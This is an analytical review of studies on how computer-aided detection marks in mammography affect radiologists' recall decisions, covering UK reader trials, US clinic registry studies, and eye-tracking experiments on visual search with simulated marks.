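Paul Taylor and colleagues at University College London ran that trial with 50 experienced film readers: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. Each reader judged 180 cases twice, at least a week apart, once with marks from the commercial product R2 ImageChecker and once without. Each time, they decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Sixty of the cases were cancers, including 20 that screening had originally missed. On average, the marks had no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity.

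A group at City University in London suspected that the marks had effects that this average didn't show. In the trial's data, they found that readers who were unsure about a healthy case without the software tended to move towards the correct decision, "no recall", when they used it. The readers seemed to find a lack of marks reassuring. If so, it might also reassure them about a cancer that the software had left unmarked, but the trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly.

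Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, put marks only in the wrong place on 11, and put no marks on the other 9. Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the marks and recalled only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cancers were just hard to see, the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without marks. This second group recalled 68%.

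| Cases | Recalled by readers with marks | Recalled by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases with marks | 8% | 13% |
| 18 healthy cases with no marks | 6% | 12% |

When the only marks were in the wrong place, readers missed 47% of the cancers, compared with 34% for readers without marks. That is an increase of about two-fifths, not the doubling reported in a later summary of the study.

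Even this rise may not be due to the misplaced marks. The readers with marks recalled fewer cases of every kind, including cancers that the software had marked correctly, where a mark should have helped. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they decided to test readers without marks only after seeing the results from readers with marks. If the readers with marks happened to be more reluctant to recall anyone, by the roughly nine points seen on correctly marked cancers, that would account for most of the 13-point fall on cancers with misplaced marks, but well under half of the 25-point fall on cancers with no marks. The evidence for harm from unmarked images is therefore much stronger than the evidence for harm from misplaced marks.

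On the unmarked images, readers in the group given marks recalled about half as many healthy cases as the other group, and slightly less than half as many cancers. Much of the change was that they were less willing to recall a case, but their ability to tell cancers from healthy cases (d′) also fell, from about 1.1 to 0.75.

The difficulty of the cancers does not explain the result. Six senior readers later looked at each cancer again, knowing where it was, and the researchers judged from their answers that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the films. When those six cancers were excluded, readers with marks still recalled only 33% of the unmarked cancers, while readers without marks recalled 54%.

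The readers' experience with the software may help explain it. In each of the trial's sets of 60 cases, only one or two cancers had no mark at all. In the new set, the software failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, and nobody had told the readers that this set would be different. Only ten readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks were more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

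Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that it can be rational to take comfort from a blank image. This software put about two marks on the average case, so a case without any was unusual. If the proportions in the trial's sets held in ordinary screening, where perhaps one woman in 200 has cancer, roughly one blank case in 500 would contain a cancer. That would justify somewhat less suspicion, but not a much shorter search.

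The researchers could not tell whether the readers had stopped searching too soon or had seen the cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark. They think both happened, even though the readers had been told to examine the films first.

### How an average can hide gains and losses

A better test of the marks compares each reader's performance with and without them. The trial allowed this because every reader had seen every case both ways, but its published results counted only decisions about whole cases. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the paper forms on which readers had drawn each suspicious area. They entered 2,889 reports on 59 cancer cases into a database and checked which areas were cancers, which the computer had marked, and which the readers had noticed.

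They set aside 14 cases that every reader had recalled both times. The other 45 contained 82 areas of cancer, and the software had correctly marked 48 of them. The table shows how the marks changed the share of these areas that readers rated as suspicious. The last column multiplies each change by the number of areas.

| Areas of cancer | Change with marks | Areas gained or lost per reader |
|---|---|---|
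| 48 correctly marked | +2.0 points | +1.0 |
| 34 unmarked or marked as the wrong type | −3.7 points | −1.3 |
| All 82 | −0.4 points | −0.3 |

With the marks, the average reader identified about one more of the marked areas and one fewer of the unmarked ones. These changes roughly cancel in the bottom row, which hides the software's effect on readers. Readers also responded to the software's mistakes. When it marked a harmless area, the share of readers who rated that area as suspicious rose by 4.9 percentage points.

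The number of recalled cancers is also an imperfect measure of how many cancers the readers saw. According to the forms, in about 13.5% of the recalls in these 45 cases, the reader recalled a woman with cancer because of some other feature of the image. Such a recall might still lead to a diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the reader saw the cancer. There were 196 of these recalls in each condition, so they do not explain the changes in the table.

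The effect of the marks may also depend on the reader. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) gave every cancer in the trial a difficulty score *d*, the share of readers who missed it without marks. They also scored each reader's discriminating ability *s* without marks, as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

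They then estimated the chance that a reader of ability *s* would recall a cancer of difficulty *d*, first with marks and then without. The impact of the marks is the difference:

impact(*d*, *s*) = *p*<sub>with marks</sub>(*d*, *s*) − *p*<sub>without marks</sub>(*d*, *s*)

Each *p* comes from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The researchers used a stepwise procedure to choose the equation's terms, adding terms such as *d*² or *d* × *s* when they improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity and removing them when they did not.

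In a map of the estimated impact, marks appeared to help most readers and hinder the best ones. The researchers used the map to choose dividing lines at *s* = 0.65 and *d* = 0.5, then checked the raw data on either side. The marks raised the 44 less discriminating readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six most discriminating readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points.

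The second effect is nine times as large as the first, but it applies to far fewer decisions. Fifty readers each judged 60 cancers, making 3,000 decisions. The 44 readers made about 1,980 of these on easier cancers, so a gain of 1.6 points means about 32 more cancers recalled. The six made only 90 decisions on harder cancers, so a loss of 14.5 points means about 13 fewer. The net gain is 19 in 3,000, or 0.6 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in this trial. A clinic with a different mix of readers and cancers could see a clear gain or loss from the same software.

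The software also helped least with the harder cancers, correctly marking only four of 15, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones. Without marks, the six best readers recalled 40% of the harder cancers and the others 29%. The best readers were thus finding cancers that both their colleagues and the software tended to miss, so deferring to the software could harm their performance the most.

### Doubts about the best readers

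This last result is well known but fragile. It comes from only six people and 15 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points. Even that interval is too narrow, because the researchers, who describe the analysis as exploratory, chose the cutoffs after seeing where the effect was largest. Taylor's team had found no evidence that marks affected more and less able readers differently.

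Regression towards the mean is a more specific worry. People picked for an unusually good score on one occasion tend to score closer to the average on the next, even if nothing else changes. Povyakalo and colleagues picked their six best readers by their scores without marks, then compared those scores with the same readers' scores with marks. They reply that readers' discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, so picking the most discriminating readers should not have favoured those who had detected unusually many cancers by chance.

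The reply is only partly convincing. The correlation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08), and the six readers found more of the harder cancers than their colleagues. If that advantage had been pure luck, they would have fallen from 40% to about 29% on a second reading with or without marks, which would account for 11 of the 14.5 points. Some of the advantage was presumably skill, so luck probably explains less than this, but the true effect of the marks could still be much smaller than the published one.

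The 2008 analysis handled the problem better by scoring readers and areas of cancer on both sets of readings combined. It still found that marks hindered the most able 10% to 20% of readers on areas of medium difficulty and helped the less able majority. However, the software had correctly marked the areas in that part of the analysis, so the best readers could not have done worse there by taking a missing mark to mean no cancer. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the marks distracted them, or that they had seen so many false marks that a mark made them less suspicious of a doubtful feature. The second explanation would be distrust of the marks rather than over-reliance on them.

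The same trial has produced two accounts of how marks might harm expert readers, and neither is firmly established. The more general finding is that readers do better on marked cancers and worse on unmarked ones. It is more reliable because it uses all 50 readers and doesn't depend on sorting them by skill.

### Test sets and ordinary screening

In all of these experiments, cancers made up a far larger share of the cases than a radiologist would normally see. They were a third of the cases in the trial and half of those in the 2004 experiment. Radiologists who expect many cancers may search differently, and an earlier comparison found that radiologists' accuracy on test sets corresponded poorly to their accuracy at work. The high share of cancers could make the difference between readers with and without marks larger or smaller than it would be in a clinic, but it cannot by itself explain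 why readers with marks did worse, since both groups judged the same films.

*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* used films closer to ordinary practice, from women who attended two British screening centres in 1996. They included 315 cancers and 861 randomly chosen healthy cases. Readers using CAD were more likely to recall cases with marks, whether or not the woman had cancer, and more likely to recall healthy cases with larger marks. The marks may have influenced these decisions, but detectors mark things that look suspicious, so readers might have recalled the same women anyway. The study did not test this by having the same readers judge the films without marks.

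In an American experiment, Stephen Taplin and colleagues compared how radiologists read mammograms with and without the marking software, using 341 mammograms picked from more than 56,000 taken between 1996 and 1998. According to Patient Care Online, radiologists identified 37.4% of the visible cancers the software had left unmarked when they worked without it, and 30.1% when they used it. For marked cancers, the rates were almost the same, at 82.7% without the software and 83.1% with it.

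The loss on unmarked cancers was therefore about 7 points in Taplin's experiment and 4 in the British trial, compared with 25 in the 2004 experiment. The two smaller figures are probably closer to the truth, because those studies compared readers with themselves and used software that performed about as its users expected. The 2004 figure is a better guide to what might happen when a familiar detector suddenly gets worse without anyone telling its users.

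Gains on marked cancers can offset losses on unmarked ones if the software marks enough cancers. In the British trial, readers gained 2.0 points on marked areas of cancer and lost 3.7 on unmarked ones, so the software would have had to mark about 65% of the areas to offset the loss, but it marked 59%. In Taplin's experiment, the gain on marked cancers was so small that the software would have had to mark about 95% of cancers. Both calculations assume that readers would not relax further as the software improved.

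## Computer marks in American breast screening, 1998 to 2015

American clinics adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks mammograms, before anyone had shown that it helped patients. The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of the screening mammograms that Medicare covered. These figures come from *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), which put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year. Medicare paid about $7 per examination, and many private insurers paid more than $20.

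Most of the early evidence came from counting how many cancers the software marked in collections of selected mammograms. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a 2000 study in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have prevented 77% of those misses. That estimate assumes a radiologist would act on every correct mark.

Freer and Ulissey tried the software on 12,860 women in a Texas clinic and published their results in 2001. The radiologist recorded a decision on each mammogram, looked at the marks, and then recorded a second decision. The marks raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49 and the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%. That is about 150 extra recalls for eight extra cancers, or 19 recalls per extra cancer, roughly the same ratio as before the radiologists saw the marks.

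### Clinics with and without the marks

Three later studies of everyday practice were much less encouraging. Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, led two of them, and Lehman led the third. All three used registries that link each mammogram to any cancer diagnosed in the following year.

| Comparison | Sensitivity without marks | Sensitivity with marks | Specificity without marks | Specificity with marks |
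|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's 2007 study, seven clinics before and after adopting CAD | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Fenton's 2011 study, clinics that adopted CAD | No significant change | No significant change | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Lehman and colleagues, all 271 radiologists | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Lehman and colleagues, 107 radiologists who read both ways | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

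Fenton's 2007 study covered 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted CAD, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and biopsies increased by a fifth. The number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. The apparent rise in sensitivity is based on only 156 cancers read with marks and could easily be due to chance. Even assuming some benefit, Fenton's group estimated that the marks led to 157 more recalls and 15 more biopsies for each additional cancer found. That is about eight times as many recalls per additional cancer as in Freer and Ulissey's clinic.

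The formula for d′ gives about 2.1 for those seven clinics both before and after they adopted CAD. Their radiologists had become more willing to recall women but no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* cites the study for a stronger conclusion, that CAD reduced overall accuracy. That conclusion is based on an AUC of 0.87 with marks and 0.92 without, which comes from comparing the adopters with all 43 clinics. Fenton's group adjusted for patients' age, radiologists' experience and many other factors, but some of the gap may still reflect differences between clinics.

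Fenton's 2011 study was larger, with 1.6 million mammograms from 90 clinics, 25 of which used CAD. According to NEJM Clinician, the recall rate at the clinics that adopted it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, a much smaller increase than in the 2007 study. Sensitivity did not change, and the invasive cancers that radiologists found with marks were no smaller or less advanced than those found without them.

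Both studies mostly covered film mammograms and radiologists who were new to the software. Lehman and colleagues therefore looked only at digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, 495,818 read with marks and 129,807 without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit.

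With marks, radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct), 1.2 cases per 1,000 instead of 0.9. The software is good at marking the calcium specks that often accompany these cells. The detection rate for invasive cancers did not rise. Ductal carcinoma in situ grows more slowly than invasive cancer and some cases may never threaten the woman's life, so finding more of it is a less certain benefit than finding more invasive cancers.

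The last row of the table is the most worrying, because comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, but it is also the least secure. These 107 radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without marks. If cancer was as common in those as in the whole study, they included about 230 cancers, and a difference of 6.3 percentage points amounts to about 15 of them. The radiologists also read different women's mammograms in the two conditions, often at different sites, and some clinics may have saved the software for harder cases. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result. It is consistent with the reader experiments on unmarked cancers, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

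### Two thousand false marks for five cancers

False marks heavily outnumber correct ones in screening. Suppose, in round numbers, that 1,000 women are screened with four images each, and six of them have cancer. The detector marks 90% of cancers and makes an average of 0.5 false marks per image.

- Cancers marked: 6 × 0.90 = 5.4, or about five
- False marks: 1,000 × 4 × 0.5 = 2,000

If each marked cancer gets one mark, about one mark in 370 is correct, so a radiologist who dismissed every mark would be right more than 99% of the time.

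Most of the correct marks don't help either, because the radiologist would have seen those cancers anyway. If a radiologist working alone misses 15% of cancers, or 0.9 of the six, and the detector marks 90% of those, it makes 0.8 useful marks per 1,000 women, or one for every 2,500 false ones. Lehman and colleagues reach a similar figure of 2,000 to 4,000. A radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year would see one or two useful marks a year, and might not learn until much later that they were useful.

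In *Interpretation time for screening mammography* (2020), Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues counted an average of 2.8 computer marks per examination at a Texas cancer centre. Only 22% of examinations had no marks, so recalling every woman with a mark would have meant recalling more than three-quarters of the women screened. Radiologists therefore have to reject nearly all marks, and those in Freer and Ulissey's clinic rejected 97.4%. Judging by the experiments on alarms, such a high rate of false marks should produce a strong cry wolf effect. But a high rejection rate is a sign of distrust only if radiologists are also rejecting marks that should have changed their minds.

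### Correct marks that radiologists dismissed

In *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012), Robert Nishikawa's group at the University of Chicago had eight radiologists read 300 mammograms, including 66 with cancers that radiologists had missed in ordinary practice. They judged each case, checked the computer's marks and then judged it again. On average they ignored 71% of the correct marks. The marks still raised their sensitivity by about a tenth, and their recall rate by slightly more.

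Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD* gives more detail from an early presentation of the work. The software made about two false marks per case, and the radiologists correctly ignored most of them. When a cancer was visible in two views of the breast, the radiologists were twice as likely to reject a correct mark if the software had marked the cancer in only one view. A radiologist might reasonably take the missing second mark as a sign of a false alarm. The cancers marked in only one view were also often harder to see, so the radiologists may have been responding to the image as much as to the software.

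A British trial from 2008 gives a much lower figure. AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers* reports that the trial's readers, working alone with marks, dismissed 12% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly. The 12% is a share of all correctly marked cancers, including obvious ones that nobody needed a mark to find. The cancers Nishikawa studied had each already been missed by a radiologist, so his 71% is the better guide to what happens when a mark could make a difference. The rate may be higher still in ordinary screening, where a far smaller share of marks are correct.

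Radiologists who dismiss a mark may still have looked at it. Schwartz and colleagues expected radiologists to skip the marks when there were many, and timed ten radiologists on 1,832 mammograms. After allowing for the number of images, the density of the breast and the radiologist's verdict, each extra mark lengthened the typical reading by about 4%, or five seconds on a two-minute reading. Reading times cannot show where the radiologists looked, and heavily marked mammograms may be harder in ways the researchers did not measure. Still, the result suggests that radiologists usually inspect marks before rejecting them, in which case missing a marked cancer would be a decision error.

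Radiologists do not reject every mark. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 older mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancers were found only after a radiologist had judged the mammogram clear. With marks, the radiologists recalled 42% of these women instead of 32%, but also 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. Their d′ was about 0.5 with or without marks, so the marks had again made them more willing to recall women but no better at telling which ones had cancer. Radiologists still reject some correct marks from better detectors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that an AI program had correctly flagged.

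### One reader with marks, or two readers

Some of the software's defenders compared it to a second human reader. In *double reading*, two people read each mammogram independently, which is standard in many European screening programmes but not in the United States. If software could do the second reader's work, it might be worth having even if most of its marks were false.

A large private practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, switched from double reading to single reading with CAD in 2003. Gromet (2008), in *Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection to Double Reading of Screening Mammograms*, reviewed 231,221 of its mammograms. After the switch, the recall rate fell from 11.9% to 10.6%, and sensitivity was slightly but not significantly higher. Gromet concluded that CAD improved the performance of a single reader. But the two methods were used on different women in different years, and Azavedo,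 Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, rated the study's quality as low.

Fiona Gilbert and colleagues avoided that weakness in the British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). For more than 28,000 women at three English centres, two people read the films without marks and a third read them with marks. The pairs found 199 of the 227 cancers and the single readers found 198. The single readers recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

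The pairs found 29 cancers that the single readers missed, but missed 28 that the single readers found. Cardiovascular Business' *Mammo CAD, double reading each have advantages; neither infallible* reports that the software marked every cancer appearing as calcium specks but only half of those appearing as distortions in the tissue pattern. The pairs were better at finding the distortions.

This is the best evidence in the software's favour, since the same women had both kinds of reading. But the trial did not measure the effect of the marks, because it did not include single readers who worked without them. Double reading had raised cancer detection by 4% to 14% in earlier studies, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008). If the British single readers would have fallen short by that much without the marks, the marks made up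 the difference. The trial's readers also recalled fewer than half as many women as American radiologists did, so the software might have had a different effect in an American clinic.

### Nishikawa's objection to before-and-after studies

Nishikawa argued that most studies of CAD in practice could not have detected a benefit. In his example, described in AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011), 100 new cancers become visible in a population each year. Radiologists miss 20 of them and find those 20 at the next year's screening. CAD then cuts the number missed from 20 to 10.

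| Year | New cancers | Left from the year before | Missed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before CAD | 100 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| First year with CAD | 100 | 20 | 10 | 110 |
| Second year with CAD | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The number of cancers found rises for one year and then returns to 100, because radiologists have already found some of the cancers that would otherwise have been left for later years. Ten women a year still benefit because their cancers are found a year sooner. A researcher who compared the detection rate before CAD with the rate some years later would see no difference.

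The problem also affects sensitivity as the registries measure it. Lehman and colleagues followed each woman for 12 months or until her next screening mammogram, whichever came first. If a radiologist missed a cancer that another found at the next screening, the first reading did not count as a miss. In Nishikawa's example, such a registry would record perfect sensitivity both before and after CAD. In practice, some missed cancers cause symptoms between screenings, and the registry could detect an improvement only in those cases.

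Nishikawa preferred studies like Freer and Ulissey's, in which the radiologist records a decision before and after seeing the marks on the same mammogram. In seven of these, CAD increased the number of cancers found by 9.3% and the number of recalls by 12.4%. Nishikawa acknowledged that this method has its own bias. A radiologist who knows that the marks are coming may skim the images the first time, and cancers that a careful first reading would have found are then attributed to the marks.

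The objection is a good reason to doubt that equal detection rates mean CAD has no benefit, but it does not explain why recalls and biopsies rose in Fenton's first study, or why Lehman's 107 radiologists did worse with marks. Nishikawa recommended checking whether cancers were found smaller and earlier, instead of whether more were found, but Fenton's 2011 study had already checked this and found no improvement. According to Schwartz and colleagues, some of the same researchers later found that CAD helped radiologists detect invasive cancers at an earlier stage, so this part of the dispute remains unsettled.

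### Different causes of the same average

Whether the software or its users were at fault was still open to debate in 2012, as Radiology Today put it. The registries could not settle the matter because they recorded whether a radiologist had used CAD, but not which cancers it had marked. Overall sensitivity combines two rates that they could not separate:

sensitivity = *m* × *p*<sub>marked</sub> + (1 − *m*) × *p*<sub>unmarked</sub>

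Here *m* is the share of cancers the software marks, and each *p* is the share of those cancers that the radiologist reports. The invented figures below show that very different problems can give the same total. In every row, radiologists find 85 of 100 cancers both with and without CAD.

| Problem | Cancers marked | Marked cancers found, without and with CAD | Unmarked cancers found, without and with CAD |
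|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists ignore the marks | 90 | 80 and 80 | 5 and 5 |
| Radiologists search less where there is no mark | 80 | 74 and 77 | 11 and 8 |
| The software marks only cancers that radiologists already see | 70 | 70 and 70 | 15 and 15 |

Each problem would need a different remedy. Radiologists who ignore correct marks need fewer false ones, or some sign of which marks to take seriously. Those who neglect unmarked areas might do better if they first read the images unaided. The FDA already required this for digital mammograms, but the rule could not guarantee that the unaided reading was careful. If the software marks only obvious cancers, it needs a better detector, because changing how people use it will not help.

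The reader experiments and the British trial suggest that all three problems were present, but how much each contributed in American clinics is unknown.

### Calls to end the payment

Lehman and colleagues concluded in 2015 that insurers were paying extra for a technology with no established benefit to women. Fenton argued in an editorial published with their study that Medicare should stop covering CAD (Imaging Technology News, 2015). Neither denied that better software, or better training in its use, might help.

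Clinics kept using CAD after Lehman's results appeared in 2015. Schwartz and colleagues cite a survey of 400 American mammography sites in which 90.2% used CAD for screening in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. By 2020 developers were adapting CAD to tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices, and using AI to reduce false marks.

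## Eye tracking in a laboratory search for a letter

In a laboratory experiment, unlike in the clinic registries, researchers can choose which targets to mark and track people's eyes as they search. *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) reports such an experiment. Trafton Drew, who led the work in Boston, told Ridley (*CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, 2012) that they did it partly because Fenton's 2011 study had found little benefit from the marks in American clinics.

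### A T hidden in noise

The 47 observers had no training in reading medical images. They searched for a letter T among Ls on a background of cloud-like noise. Half of the displays contained one T and the rest contained none. Observers clicked on the T if they found it, or on an "absent" button if they gave up, and then rated their confidence.

About half of the observers worked without marks. The others searched the same displays with simulated CAD marks, which were red circles around 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls. The researchers told them to use the circles but warned that the system would sometimes miss a T or circle an L.

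In the first of two experiments, the noise was heavy, so the letters were hard to see but easy to tell apart once seen. Observers who worked without marks found about 81% of the Ts. Observers with marks found 97% of the circled Ts but only 56% of the uncircled ones, a gain of 16 percentage points and a loss of 25. This loss is about as large as that in Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 experiment, and several times the 4 to 7 points in the studies that compared film readers with themselves. Each group had only about a dozen people, but the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

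The eye tracker showed that observers given marks were more likely to miss an uncircled T without ever looking at it. At least some of the extra misses were therefore search errors, not decision errors.

### How many targets the marks must cover

The share of all Ts that observers find depends on *m*, the share that the detector marks:

share found = *m* × 97% + (1 − *m*) × 56%

With *m* at 0.75, this gives 73% + 14%, or about 87%. Observers with marks found more Ts than observers without them, who found 81%. But d′, which measures how well they told Ts from Ls, rose only slightly, from 2.20 to 2.26, so false alarms must have risen along with hits. Applying the formula for d′ to the group averages suggests that false alarms rose from about 9% of the displays without a T to about 13%.

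Highlighting raised the detection rate by 16 percentage points for the three-quarters of Ts that were marked, which added 12 points to the overall rate. It lowered detection by 25 points for the unmarked quarter, which subtracted about six. Drew told Ridley that the benefit and the harm roughly cancelled out, which is true of d′ but not of the number of Ts found.

A worse detector would turn the gain into a loss. The break-even point is the value of *m* at which observers find the same 81% with marks as without:

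97*m* + 56(1 − *m*) = 81, so *m* = 25/41, or about 0.61

If the detector marked fewer than about 61% of the Ts, observers would find fewer with it than without it. If it marked 50%, they would find about 77% of the Ts. The same calculation gave about 65% for the British mammogram trial and 95% for Taplin's experiment.

All of these figures assume that people would find the same share of marked and unmarked targets however accurate the detector was. That is doubtful, because people who keep finding targets outside the circles might search those areas more carefully, and people who never find one there might search them even less.

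### Letters that are easy to see

In the second experiment, Drew and colleagues reduced the noise and made the Ts and Ls more alike. This made the letters easy to see but hard to identify, so the task resembled deciding whether a visible lump is malignant. The circles did not measurably help, and observers were not significantly worse at finding uncircled Ts.

The most likely reason is that observers could see where the letters were without the circles. In heavy noise, an observer can easily overlook a faint uncircled letter, but when every letter stands out, the observer can check them one by one, and an uncircled T is no harder to notice than a circled one. The circles could still have helped with identification, since a circled letter was more likely to be a T, but observers gained little from that information. With so few people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest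 harmful effect of the circles.

The researchers also measured how much of each display the observers examined. In the first experiment, the result depended on how large an area around the point of gaze the researchers assumed a person takes in. In the second, observers with marks clearly examined less of the display but did not miss significantly more uncircled Ts. Examining less of an image does harm only if the skipped part might contain a target, and these observers' eyes may have moved straight from letter to letter, skipping the noise in between.

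### A box around every letter

Two explanations could account for the losses in the first experiment. The circles may have drawn observers' attention away from the uncircled letters, or observers may have checked the circled letters and then stopped searching sooner. Response times did not differ significantly between the groups, which seems to favour the first explanation.

In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025) had students at the University of Manchester search for a T in displays of 24 letters. Half of the displays contained one. To isolate the effect of drawing attention to a place, they put a yellow box around every letter, which showed where the letters were but not which one was the T. Each display appeared twice. In one experiment, 20 students saw every display once with boxes and once without.

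The boxes reduced misses of the faintest Ts but had no reliable effect on misses of clearer ones. They also brought students' eyes closer to the letters, especially the faint ones. When students missed a faint T without boxes, they had usually never looked near it, but when they missed one with boxes, they usually had, so the remaining misses were mostly recognition errors. The boxes helped mainly by drawing students' eyes to letters they would otherwise have skipped. This fits Drew's two experiments, in which marks mattered when letters were hard to see and made little difference when they were not.

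The boxes did not make students give up sooner. Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025) report in *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, a conference summary of the same work, that boxes changed neither accuracy nor response times on displays without a T. Highlights can therefore change where people look without changing how long they search. The experiments did not test whether marked letters take attention away from unmarked ones, because each display had boxes around either all of its letters or none.

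Li and colleagues showed each display twice, which let them separate random misses from repeated ones. Suppose a student misses 20% of the Ts on each showing. If the misses are random, the student will miss the same T both times in only 4% of cases (0.20 × 0.20). If the student consistently misses particular Ts, the figure will be closer to 20%. In hard displays, both kinds of miss occurred, and the boxes mostly reduced the repeated ones. A second look by the same person would catch many random misses but few repeated ones, so boxes can help people find Ts that they would miss again on a second look.

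Marking everything slows the search. In a second experiment, in which only a quarter of the displays had boxes, students took longer to find the clearer Ts when the boxes were present. Each box on a faint L gives the searcher one more letter to reject. An X-ray has no fixed set of items to box, so the nearest equivalent would be a detector with a very low threshold, which would leave radiologists with many false marks.

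### Reliable circles and early quitting

*Early quitting* means ending a search sooner than one otherwise would, and so missing targets that a longer search would have found. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested whether circles cause early quitting and whether the effect depends on how often the circles are right. They analysed data from 163 people, most of whom took part online. Each person searched 300 displays of 12 letters on noise designed to resemble breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T.

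One group saw no circles. For the other two groups, every display with a T had one circle. It surrounded the T in 75% of these displays for one group and 25% for the other. Half of the displays without a T had a circle around an L. The researchers told the two groups that saw circles that the circles would sometimes surround the T, but not how often.

| | No circles | Circles on the T 25% of the time | Circles on the T 75% of the time |
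|---|---|---|---|
| All Ts found | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Ts found when circled | – | 84% | 89% |
| Ts found when the circle was on an L | – | 62% | 42% |
| Time to answer "absent", displays with a circled L | – | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |
| Time to answer "absent", displays without a circle | 4.4 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

The reliable circles helped overall but did serious harm when they were wrong. People found only 42% of the Ts when a reliable circle was on an L, compared with 63% when there were no circles. They also took about a second less to decide that a T was absent. The unreliable circles caused neither problem, even though people used them to find circled Ts faster and more often than people without circles did.

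These results test the assumption behind the break-even calculation. The group whose circles were right 25% of the time found 67% of the Ts, slightly more than people without circles, because they kept searching the other letters. If people always found 89% of circled Ts and 42% of the others, that group would have found about 54%. Drew's figure of 61% is therefore a poor guide to a detector that its users know to be weak. It is more relevant to a detector that has become worse without its users noticing, as in Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 experiment. The assumption may also overstate the benefit of better detectors, since people may search unmarked areas less as the marks become more reliable.

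Quitting early was partly a reasonable response to the odds, because a search that is less likely to succeed is worth less time. When the circled letter was an L, there was a T somewhere else in 25 of 125 displays (20%) with reliable circles and 75 of 175 (43%) with unreliable ones. People's average guesses were fairly close, at 23% and 37%. (Moher and colleagues give the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but those are shares of all displays with a circle, including those with the circle on the T.) Still, a longer search here took only a few more seconds, and a radiologist who saved those seconds might miss a cancer.

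Most of the change came from a general habit. People with reliable circles answered "absent" about 0.8 seconds sooner than people without circles, even when the display had no circle. A circle on an L made them only another quarter of a second faster. People who work with reliable marks may therefore search every image less thoroughly, marked or not.

### Bright objects that mean nothing

People can also quit a search early when they have no reason to trust the highlighted object. In *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search* (Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues, 2025), people looked for a vertical blue line among tilted blue ones. On half of the displays, one line was large and red, appeared slightly late and was never the target. The 40 people in the analysis missed 6.5% of targets when the red line was present and 4.2% when it wasn't. They also answered "absent" a little sooner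 when it was present, after 1.65 seconds rather than 1.73.

People avoided looking at the red line, though the researchers had expected it to draw their eyes. When there was no target, they looked at the red line on 16% of displays and at an ordinary comparison line on 46%. They missed more targets when the red line was present, even on displays where they never looked at it. The red line increased both search errors and decision errors. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that ignoring the line takes up working memory, which leaves less for guiding the search. If so, a radiologist who has learned to ignore false marks might still search less well because of them.

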